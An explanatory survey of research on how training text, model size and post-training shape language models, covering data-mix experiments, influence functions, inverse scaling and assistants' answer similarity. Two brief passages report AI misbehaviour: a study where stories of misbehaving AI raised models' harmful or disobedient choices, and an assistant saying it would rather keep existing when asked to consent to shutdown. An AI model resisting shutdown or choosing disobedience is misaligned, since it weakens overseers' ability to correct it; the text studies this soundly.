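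The same method can reduce a gender bias. In one test sentence, a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design", and the model has to identify who "she" is. Models are more accurate when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the profession. The team found documents that mentioned professions for which the model showed this bias and changed the pronouns to the less stereotypical gender, without checking that they referred to the people with those jobs. After retraining, the gap in accuracy shrank at both model sizes, for mostly male and for mostly female professions.

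These edits cover at most 500 steps early in training. They show that the documents helped the model learn a fact at that point, but the effect might fade in a full run because the same facts would appear again later.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, instead trained models with 163 million weights from scratch. They studied how a model answers prompts such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is about 15 times as large, but the OLMo 2 training text mentions France about three times as often. A model could pick the country that appears more often in its training text, always pick the one in a certain position in the question, or compare the areas. The team tested how well each of these rules predicted the model's choices over many pairs of countries.

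They mixed ordinary text with different amounts of text that states such comparisons correctly:

- With none, or with 0.01 percent, the model first favored the more frequently mentioned country and then settled into choosing by position. It never learned to compare.
- With 0.1 percent, it went through both of these stages and began to compare areas after about 2,500 training steps.
- With 1 percent, it went straight from frequency to comparing areas.

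The early preference for familiar names was the same in all of these runs, so the comparison sentences didn't cause it. It weakened when the team selected text in which every country appeared about equally often, and almost vanished when the added sentences were balanced in the same way. Selecting text like this also changes its subject matter, which the experiment doesn't control for. Two models with the same design and 99 percent of their text in common can answer the France question by different methods, though their answers would look the same on pairs where the methods agree.

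Small additions to the training text can also matter in longer training runs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes base models trained on about 550 billion tokens, with varying text about artificial intelligence. On one set of questions about how an AI should act, the model trained on unedited text chose a harmful or disobedient option 45 percent of the time. This rose to 51 percent when about 1 percent of the training text consisted of stories and articles in which AI systems behave badly, and fell to 9 percent with a similar amount about AI systems that behave well. Most web pages contain nothing about how an AI should act, so the added text may have provided much of what these models learned on the subject.

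### Inferring the training text from what a model writes

Most developers don't publish their training text, but a base model's output reveals some of what that text contains. When the model receives only the marker that opens a document, it supplies both the subject and the style. If it matched its corpus perfectly, sampling from it this way would produce each kind of document as often as it appears in the corpus.

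In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used text generated by 92 open base models to estimate what kinds of text the models were trained on. They sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model at a temperature of 1 and had another language model sort them by type. Among models whose training text is public, the share of web-like text in the samples correlated strongly with its share in the training text (0.92), and the correlations for reference and academic text were nearly as strong. The correlation was weaker for code (0.68) and much weaker for books (0.37).

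A sorting program also makes mistakes, but its totals can be corrected if the error rates are known. Suppose it labels 90 percent of real web pages as web, but also 30 percent of books. If it labels 72 percent of a model's texts as web, the true share x satisfies 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.72, so x is 70 percent. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) solves the same problem for many categories at once. Its score is 100 percent when the estimated mix is exactly right and falls by one point for each percentage point of text assigned to the wrong category. With six broad categories, the method scored about 95 percent for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA and for an early 1-billion-weight OLMo, and 79 percent for a third model, Amber. With 17 of the Pile's 22 parts (the study left out five over copyright), it scored between 62 and 66 percent, and with 87 programming languages only 30 percent. The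 method needs a list of possible sources, so it can't detect a source missing from that list.

Knowing the mix of training text helps predict what a model can do. Liu and colleagues first predicted each model's test scores from its size and the number of tokens it was trained on, then added details of its design, its documented data and its unprompted text. These details reduced the average prediction error on every test, by 3 to 28 percent. The error fell most on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 9.5 points to 6.9, and least on a mathematics test. Size and amount of text remained the strongest predictors, followed by data and then details of design. Models with more code in their training text were better at programming, but those with more than 20 to 25 percent code tended to do worse on language tests. Models that wrote more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA,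 a test built around common misconceptions.

These are correlations among models that differ in many ways. A developer who wants a good programming assistant adds code to the training text, but probably makes other choices with the same aim. Liu and colleagues therefore trained several models with 460 million weights on different mixes of text, and the results mostly agreed with the predictions. One comparison on TruthfulQA either matched or contradicted the prediction, depending on how they scored it.

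### From small models to large ones

Many developers of large models start from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, but clean and filter it differently, and these differences can be detected in the resulting text. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier to tell which of three corpora made from Common Crawl a passage came from. It was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. With only two of the corpora, it was right 88 percent of the time, while two machine learning researchers were right 63 percent of the time. Part of the difference between the corpora is formatting, since accuracy fell to 72 percent when Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and similar features. Another part is subject matter. *Organize the Web* (2025) points out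 that a filter meant to select good pages also changes the balance of topics and formats.

The marks in the training text carry over into what models write and how well they predict. Mansour and Heckel trained small models on each of seven web corpora, including C4 and RefinedWeb. On passages from RefinedWeb, the C4 model needed about 0.39 more bits per token than the RefinedWeb model. On passages from C4, the RefinedWeb model needed about 0.17 more than the C4 model. A model trained on an equal mixture of all seven corpora, with no more text in total, came within about 0.1 bits per token of the model trained only on the corpus being tested, for both C4 and RefinedWeb. Broad mixtures therefore make models more alike, and two commercial developers who both use them should end up with models far more similar than Vaira and colleagues' students.

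It is less certain that results from small models hold for large ones. The clearest support comes from Kim and colleagues, whose ranking of corpora held at all three of their model sizes. They also tried their filter in the later training of a model with 30 billion weights. On MMLU, a broad exam, training on 200 billion tokens, with web pages chosen to match the tests, gave 70 percent of the improvement that 2 trillion tokens of the usual mix gave. The two runs differed in length as well as content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content. Chan and colleagues saw the same sequence of frequency, position and correct comparison in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, though only the larger ones reached the last stage. They didn't edit the training text of these models, so the evidence that data is the cause still comes from the small models.

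Two larger studies address the question directly, but only with models of up to about 1 billion weights. *DataDecide* (2025) tests whether small training runs can pick the best corpus for a larger run, using 1,050 models trained on 25 versions of a corpus, at 14 sizes and with three seeds. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) runs a similar test with 23 versions and also varies the learning rate of the small runs, since a poor learning rate could make a good corpus look bad.

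The direction of an effect probably carries over from small models to large ones more often than its size does. More text on a subject should help a large model with that subject, as it helps a small one, but a 20-point gap between student models with 58 million weights is a poor guide to the gap between two commercial models. Commercial models have also been through post-training, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether the effect of word frequencies survives it. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that model families still favor different topics when the prompt is close to empty. These differences could come from the web pages the models learned from or from the examples their developers added afterwards.

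## What does a model's size change?

Larger language models usually write better text, but comparing well-known models doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from size. In June 2023, Asterisk's *Growing Up Overnight* showed how four models, each among the best of its time, continued the same four prompts. One prompt was "It was the best of times", the opening words of Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*.

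| Model | Year | Weights | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-1B | 2016 | 1 billion | Broken fragments about airlines, prices and fares |
| GPT | 2018 | 117 million | Finishes Dickens's phrase, then a narrator travels back to Los Angeles |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.5 billion | Finishes the phrase, then a student describes life in San Francisco |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 175 billion | Quotes several more lines, names the novel and discusses it |

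The continuations improve from each row to the next, but the models don't always get larger. LM-1B has more than eight times as many weights as GPT but writes much worse, because it predates the transformer. The training text probably changed too, since GPT's continuations read like dialogue from a novel and GPT-2's like web articles. GPT-3.5 also had post-training, which would explain why it answers most of the prompts with a tidy essay. Chance also affects the comparison, because most of the models have only one printed continuation per prompt.

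Comparing models within one family avoids most of these problems. In the Pythia models, even a modest increase in size shifts the predictions more than a change of seed does.

### What a small model leaves out

Training lowers the average penalty over all tokens, so the benefit of learning a pattern depends on how often it applies and how many bits it saves each time. If a rule of grammar applies at one token in 50 and saves 2 bits each time, learning it lowers the average penalty by 0.04 bits per token. A fact about a minor composer might save 10 bits but apply only once in 10 million tokens, so learning it would lower the average by 0.000001 bits per token, which is 1/40,000 of the benefit of learning the rule of grammar.

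A large model can learn both common patterns and rare facts, such as details about a little-known composer. A small model has fewer weights to handle every context, so an adjustment that improves its predictions about the composer is more likely to make other predictions worse, and training tends to undo it. Local patterns are also easier for a small model to learn than patterns that span long passages. A model can learn that "the" often follows "of" by looking at a single token, but working out who "she" refers to may require combining information from several sentences.

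Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, proved a version of this for a much simpler network. It has one layer of attention, and its prompt contains N examples of inputs and outputs that follow a linear rule. The network has to predict the output for a new input. Its size is r, the number of independent directions in the input that it can use. The best network of size r uses the r directions along which the inputs vary most and ignores the others. Each direction it keeps gets the weight

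v_i = N / ((N + 1) λ_i + Σ_j λ_j)

where λ_i is the variance of the inputs along direction i. On average, the network then recovers a share v_i · λ_i of that direction's true effect. With 20 examples and variances of 6, 3 and 1, a network that can use all three directions recovers 88, 82 and 65 percent of their effects. A network of size 1 recovers 88 percent of the first and nothing of the other two.

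Real language models are far more complicated than the networks in the proof, and "varies most" corresponds only loosely to "occurs most often". The proof also implies that wrong labels in the examples mislead a larger network more easily, because a smaller network is unaffected by noise along the directions it ignores.

### Fluent but unlikely text

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), Xia, Artetxe and colleagues looked for text that small models give a higher probability than large ones do. They used Meta's open OPT models, which have 125 million to 175 billion weights and were all trained on the same text. They found it hard to write passages by hand that the smaller models gave a higher probability. When they replaced some or all of the tokens in ordinary text with random ones, the larger models still gave the result a higher probability than the smaller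 ones did. The larger models also gave a higher probability to wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

So the team generated the text by subtracting, at each step, the 30-billion-weight model's next-token probabilities from those of the 125-million-weight model. They dropped every token with a negative result and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Applied to models A and B's predictions after "The bank was", this method would give "closed" a probability of 0.80 and "robbed" 0.20, and would rule out "steep".

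After the prompt "Fortunately, the day wasn't all", the highest-scoring continuation began "that great" and described a narrator who wakes her husband and finds that she is still asleep herself. This text is grammatical, but "fortunately" rarely introduces a bad day, and a person can't find that she is still asleep. Only the 30-billion-weight model continued with "bad", followed by some time spent with family.

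Copies of the models saved during training show that models of every size first learn to give such text a higher probability. The smallest model stays at that stage, while the larger ones later lower the probability again. The gap between the 125-million and 30-billion-parameter models is built into the method, because the team used those two to generate the text. But the models in between, which were not used to generate it, also fall in order of size, as do the models of GPT-Neo, a separate family trained on the Pile.

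Xia and colleagues also found that prediction loss, the average penalty on new text, is a better indicator of a model's behavior than its number of weights. When a large model partway through training has the same loss as a small one at the end of training, the two make similar predictions and have similar average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks. Models of different sizes also learn tokens in much the same order. After a tenth of its training, a 1.3-billion-weight model had finished learning some tokens, mostly prepositions, articles and punctuation, and larger models had also finished learning these by then.

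On this evidence, size matters mainly because it allows a model to reach a lower loss, although text generated by subtraction followed the loss less closely than other text did. The evidence also comes from models trained on the same text. The encyclopaedia and BabyLM experiments showed that training on different text can give two models different strengths, which a single loss figure would not show.

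### Which training passages matter

Two models may give the same completion a high probability after learning it from different passages. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) compares which passages influenced the completions of Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. An influence function estimates how much the probability of a completion would change if the training text contained one more copy of a given passage. It calculates this from how the training loss changes near the trained weights, without retraining the model.

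In one example, a user asks an assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would rather continue existing. For the smallest model, all 20 of the most influential passages shared short strings of words with this exchange. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the largest model, the most influential passages shared few words with the exchange but had a similar theme. In one, the ship's computer Hal asks the crew to stay, and in another, a man dying of thirst in the desert faces a snake.

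Other completions showed the same change. One was code for a search procedure, with its variables renamed A, B, C and so on. One of the most influential passages for the small model mostly repeated those letters, while one of the most influential for the large model was the same procedure in another programming language. The team also translated two of the exchanges into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on these translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

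These results suggest that when a larger model learns from one text, its predictions also change for other texts on the same theme, even if they share few words. This wouldn't happen if the model only combined memorized phrases. But the results don't show how a model represents a theme, and they aren't evidence that it wants to go on existing. Grosse and colleagues think replies expressing that wish imitate similar scenes in the training text.

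They also found that a passage had almost no influence if it mentioned the content of the completion before the content of the prompt. A fact stated in one order therefore barely helped the model state it in the other, a limit that a human reader wouldn't have. The method estimates only the effect of a very small change to the training text, and the team could search only a fraction of that text. The influence estimates are also for base models, while the exchange about shutdown came from a post-trained assistant.

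### Flipped labels

Size can also determine which of two conflicting cues a model follows. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a team mostly from Google gave models prompts containing labeled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review to label. They then swapped the labels in the examples, so that every favorable review was marked "negative". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would get 0 percent.

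The small models' accuracy barely changed, because they kept using the words in their ordinary sense. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, which means it usually followed the examples.

Size wasn't the only cause. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, fell only to about the level of guessing. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31 percent, but versions trained to follow instructions never fell clearly below 50 percent. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, which restored much of the lost ability.

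The effect still appears in recent models, but at much smaller sizes. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested four Qwen3 base models on simple distinctions, such as animals against food, with twelve examples per prompt. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. Each prompt came in a normal and a flipped version, so they could split the margin into R, the pull of the examples, and P, the pull of the words' meanings. In the normal version both pull the same way, so the margin is R + P. In the flipped version they pull in opposite directions, so it is R − P.

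| Weights | Normal labels (R + P) | Flipped labels (R − P) | Examples (R) | Word meaning (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The margins are in nats, so the last flipped margin, 1.05, means odds of nearly 3 to 1 in favor of the label that fits the examples. The two pulls cancel out in the smallest model. Both get stronger with size, but the pull of the examples grows faster.

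Gao and Gao also removed parts of the attention mechanism one at a time. They found that some parts copy the label of matching examples and others weaken the pull of word meaning. The combined effect of the second group rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, along with the flipped margin. This pattern is at most suggestive, because it comes from only four models in one family. Post-training made both pulls about 2.5 times as strong in the 4-billion-weight model but left their ratio unchanged, whereas the ratio did change in the older PaLM models.

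Models do not start to follow flipped labels at a fixed size. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 assistant eight flipped examples, and it followed them for only about 52 percent of reviews. Yet *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with 1.2 or 1.3 billion weights learned flipped labels on some tasks.

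### When larger models do worse

A larger model that follows flipped labels gets a lower score, but it is arguably following the prompt correctly. On other tasks, larger models are wrong more often than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. It drew 99 entries, and 11 won prizes.

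In one winning task, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including misspellings such as "prios". Small models usually copied such errors, while larger ones more often corrected them, and even GPT-4 corrected a misspelling in one test. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger expectations about which sentences are likely. They attribute other failures to bad reasoning copied from the training text, an easier task hidden inside the real one, or correct but misleading examples in the prompt.

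Larger models depart from the prompt in the misspelling task but follow it in the flipped-label experiments. Gao and Gao's figures suggest how both results can be true. If the influence of the prompt and the influence of earlier learning both grow with size, the outcome depends on which grows faster for a given task.

Many of these trends did not continue in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested models with up to 540 billion weights on the contest's tasks, and performance still fell with size on only four of the eleven. Average performance first fell and then rose as models grew. On at least one task, performance first improved and then got worse. Extrapolating from small models can therefore wrongly predict whether performance will rise or fall in large ones.

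In recent models, inverse scaling is uncommon but hasn't disappeared:

- *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares 31 models and finds that those with at most 10 billion weights beat those with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 problems. The paper blames the large models' long-winded answers and finds that requiring brief ones can reverse the ranking. The gap on these problems is wide (66 against 42 percent), but the researchers picked the problems because they showed a gap.
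- *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) covers models that take images as well as text. A smaller model clearly beat a larger one from the same family in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent.
- *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities respect logic. If Rex is a poodle, Rex is a dog, so "dog" should be at least as probable as "poodle". In three current families, the smallest model was the most consistent and the largest was generally the least.

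In the last result, the larger models gave the broader statements lower probabilities. This may reflect how people write more than a defect in the models. People who know that Rex is a poodle often write "poodle", so a model that predicts text well could break the rule even if it has learned that poodles are dogs.

Some weaknesses hardly change with size. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models give unlikely events a higher probability than impossible ones. In one pair of sentences, the cure for a disease is discovered either by a guest, which is unlikely, or by the medication, which is impossible. When only the impossible sentence ended with a word related to the topic, as in this pair, none of the models tested did better than chance, and on average they did worse. Larger Pythia models, in a range from 14 million to 12 billion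 weights, did better on easier comparisons, but no size rose above chance on this one. If anything, the larger models got slightly worse at it as training went on.

This is likely because related words are usually good predictions, so learning to expect them lowers the penalty on nearly all text. The test also measures only the probability of a sentence, and an assistant asked directly whether a medication can discover a cure might well answer correctly. The study covers models of the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 generation, so newer ones may do better, although a newer family shows a related weakness.

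### The most useful training text may depend on size

*LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested Pythia and the more recent OLMo 3 on 199 pairs of a category and a typical feature, such as airplanes and "fast". A model that understands the connection should give "fast" a higher probability after "Airplanes with strong engines are" than after "Airplanes are". The smallest Pythia did so in 82 percent of such comparisons, the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia in 51 percent, and the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 in 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. But larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details, such as an airplane being red.

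The team then asked which properties of the training text correlated with better results. In Pythia models with up to 410 million weights, the strength of the association between a category and its feature, meaning how much more often the two appeared in the same document than chance would predict, made no difference. Pythia models with 1 billion weights or more did slightly better on pairs with a stronger association. Passages that tie the feature to a particular circumstance also seemed to help, most reliably in the largest OLMo 3 model.

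This is weak evidence that the best mix of text changes with size, because the correlations never exceed about 0.2 and only two are statistically significant. Mun and colleagues also trained models from scratch on controlled text. Models that saw only plain statements about invented categories, similar to "airplanes are fast", responded to a strengthening detail in 3 percent of checks, while models that saw the feature in varying circumstances responded in 62 percent. All of these models had 68 million weights, so the experiment shows that the kind of text matters but doesn't test whether its effect depends on size. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the ranking of whole corpora didn't depend on size.

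## Why do different assistants often give nearly the same answer?

Training text, size and the seed all make models' predictions differ, but assistants from competing companies still often give nearly the same answer to questions that have hundreds of good ones. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name a tree in one word, eight times each, and 95 percent of the answers were "oak". When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

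### The "Artificial Hivemind"

To see whether this also happens with ordinary requests, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests people had typed into a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported on 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1, choosing each token from only the most probable ones, which together made up 90 percent of the probability.

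The team compared the answers by meaning, using an embedding model. This is a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues treated values above 0.8 as a sign of repetition. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a set of phone cases.

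The paper's main example is a request for a metaphor about time, to which the 25 models gave 1,250 answers in total. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". For each request, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. If each model's answers had resembled only one another, all 50 would have come from one model. Jiang and colleagues called this similarity an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that it could make people's thinking more uniform.

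### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and with 12 topics instead of one. They also used a language model to identify what time was compared to in each of the 750 answers on that topic. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. More than thirty other comparisons were rarer. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some answers offered several metaphors. Among answers with only one metaphor, 85.1 percent used a river.

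Labeling answers from 43 of the original models in the same way put 90.2 percent under the river and only 3.3 percent under weaving. So the answers have one dominant idea, but the second group was largely a product of the plot. A flat plot leaves out most of the differences between the lists, and in the new data it captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so it is a favorable example for the original claim.

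The more serious problem is the threshold of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues compared it only with the similarity of answers to different requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that, because they share a subject, a language and usually a style. Suppose each answer's list is the sum of two parts at right angles to each other. All answers to the request share the first part, which has a squared length of 0.7. The second part represents the answer's particular idea and has a squared length of 0.3. If the parts for different ideas are also at right angles to each other, two answers with entirely different ideas will have a similarity of exactly 0.7.

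Real answers come close to this invented case. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering program did. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, so a score above that threshold doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

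Part of the effect remains. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, Jiang and colleagues found 61.2 percent of pairs above 0.8, about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the result is clearer evidence that a model repeats itself than that different models agree. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight lies between the two extremes, and nobody knows what count 25 independent writers would produce.

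Counting ideas avoids some of these problems. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) found it hard to say whether an average similarity of 0.6 meant high or low variety, so they also sorted analogies by subject area. They asked ten models for creative and varied analogies, and ten attempts by one model typically covered only about two areas.

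Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't show that there isn't one. The most important gap was the lack of human answers to compare with the models' answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models might be reproducing a human habit. The team tried to collect metaphors from people online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

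### Are people's answers more varied?

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, took human answers from OpenAssistant2, a public collection of chats written by volunteers. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with answers from about three people, and had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
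|---|---|
| two different people | 0.657 |
| two different models | 0.750 |
| one model, sampled twice | 0.857 |

The human figure supports the criticism of the original threshold, since even answers by different people are far more alike than answers to unrelated requests. But the models' answers were more alike still, with 245 of the 253 pairs of models scoring above the human average. The other eight pairs all included a very small model that often wrote nonsense outside English. Answers from two different models were more alike than answers from two people in every language except Basque.

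This partly answers the criticism by comparing models with people on the same prompts, which the original study did not do. But the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and longer texts on one subject may score as more similar because they cover more of the same points. The team cut all answers to 500 characters and found that the gap between one model and several people hardly changed, but they didn't repeat this check for pairs of different models. A similarity score also can't distinguish shared ideas from shared style, and three people per prompt is a small baseline.

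One-word answers avoid the problems of length and style, because two answers are either the same word or not. For 20 of the 96 categories in the census, Parikh could compare the models with surveys in which people listed examples of a category. The most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers on average, but only 36 percent of people's first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. "Oak" was the first tree listed by 31 percent of people, but it made up 95 percent of the models' answers. People also gave answers that the models almost never gave. "Orange" was the first fruit listed by 14 percent of people, but it appeared in only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

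Pooling eight answers from every model could distort this comparison, since each person gave only one first answer. Parikh therefore counted one vote per model in the 14 categories with full human data, and the gap remained (75 against 34 percent). The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the people were American students in about 2004, and they were listing many examples instead of naming one. A more varied group would probably make it larger. One of the two exceptions shows how narrow the group was, since 66 percent of the students named the United States first when listing countries. The models did so only twice in 820 answers.

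Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's, at least for short, open-ended questions. Someone who asks three assistants for an idea will probably get less variety than someone who asks three people. Models can also give the same wrong answer, which matters when people use agreement between assistants to check whether an answer is correct.

### Where the likeness comes from

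Assistants may give nearly the same answer because they were trained on overlapping web text, as Mansour and Heckel's results with small models suggest. If so, base models should already give most often the same answers that the assistants do.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this with metaphors. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time", the base model Llama 3.1 8B gave varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they added "Sure! Happy to help" to the start of the prompt, as an assistant might, 87 percent of the model's metaphors compared time to a river. With the same prompt, the base models of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 most often compared time to a thief (85 and 76 percent). All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

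The team then fine-tuned the Llama base model on 980 example replies. Thirty of these were metaphors, but none used the five test topics or the comparisons the team was watching for. This training still brought out a clear favorite comparison for four of the five topics. Adding one example with the existing favorite raised that favorite's share to between 48 and 92 percent, depending on the topic. After one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river 48 percent of the time. It learned the sandwich comparison only after five to seven copies of the example. Post-training can therefore create a new favorite, but a small amount of it mostly strengthens an existing one.

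This is direct evidence that some shared favorites exist before post-training. It doesn't show which web pages they came from, or whether people wrote those pages, since web text now includes replies from chatbots. A word's overall frequency doesn't explain the favorites. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers when Parikh asked for a vegetable. The top answer was more common in general use than all the other answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. These results rule out only the simplest frequency explanation, which ignores the context in which a word appears.

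Post-training is another cause, and researchers can observe its effect in models whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. Parikh measured how often three such models gave the most common answer among all 105 models.

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After training on example replies | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse replies | 58% | 43% | 19% |
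| After reinforcement learning (practice on tasks with automatic scoring) | 57% | 42% | 18% |

Training on example replies increases agreement the most. Part of this increase comes only from models learning to answer a question at all, which base models do badly. To remove this effect, Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to the group's most popular answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, against 17 percent by chance. In the 32-billion-weight OLMo, training on example replies didn't increase this share, but it made the most popular answer more probable.

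The pattern for "serendipity" was different. As a base model, the same OLMo never gave the word in 199 valid answers. After training on example replies, "serendipity" was its top answer, at 14 percent, and the later training stages reduced that share to 2 percent.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of one model, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3, that its developers had post-trained in different ways. On 15 kinds of task, they measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. A version trained on reasoning written by two other models lost 62 percent of the base model's variety at the first stage. A version trained on more varied example replies had lost 38 percent after that stage, even though it started from the already narrowed reasoning version. It lost another 23 percent of the original variety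 during training on pairs of replies. The two versions finished with 38 and 34 percent of the base model's variety, respectively. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent on average.

Some of this loss of variety is an improvement, because post-training removes wrong answers, which tend to differ from one another. Correct answers accounted for only 38 percent of the lost variety on one set of programming problems, but 83 percent on a test of following detailed instructions.

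Narrowing makes different models more alike only if they already share the same most likely answer. Suppose two models both compare time to a river with probability 0.5, a thief with 0.3 and a weaver with 0.2. If we sample one answer from each, the answers match 38 percent of the time. If post-training sharpens both distributions as a temperature of 0.5 would, they match 50 percent of the time. Models A and B, which give the highest probability to different words after "The bank was", match less often when both become sharper. The most likely answers that base models share therefore help explain why post-training tends to make assistants more alike.

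It is less clear whether similar preferences among the people who judge replies play a large part. In Parikh's three models, training on pairs of replies changed little. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models, the programs that score replies during post-training, agreed less with human ratings when people thought the answers were about equally good. If such a program favors one of several equally good answers, training could push a model towards that answer, but the study didn't test this.

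Settings can also make answers more alike. Parikh compared 25 models with their usual reasoning before the answer and with reasoning turned off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning on.

Training on the output of other models also makes assistants more alike. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier trained to tell the two models' replies apart was then right 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.5 percent before the fine-tuning and 50 percent for guessing. When they instead fine-tuned two copies of one base model, each on a different assistant's replies, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 percent of the time.

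This experiment is the most direct test of a cause, but it doesn't show that the source of the dialogues matters, because two models trained on the same human-written replies might have become just as similar. It's also unclear how far the cause applies to commercial assistants, since few developers publish their training examples. OLMo's are published, and they include text from DeepSeek-R1 and several GPT models.

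### Telling assistants apart

Despite this likeness, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that could identify an assistant from a single reply. They collected 11,000 replies to the same prompts from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then trained the classifier on 10,000 replies from each assistant and tested it on the rest. It named the right assistant 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, the researchers themselves were right only 60 to 70 percent of the time when choosing between just two models.

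To find out which cues mattered, Sun and colleagues altered the replies and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Version of the reply | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
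| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

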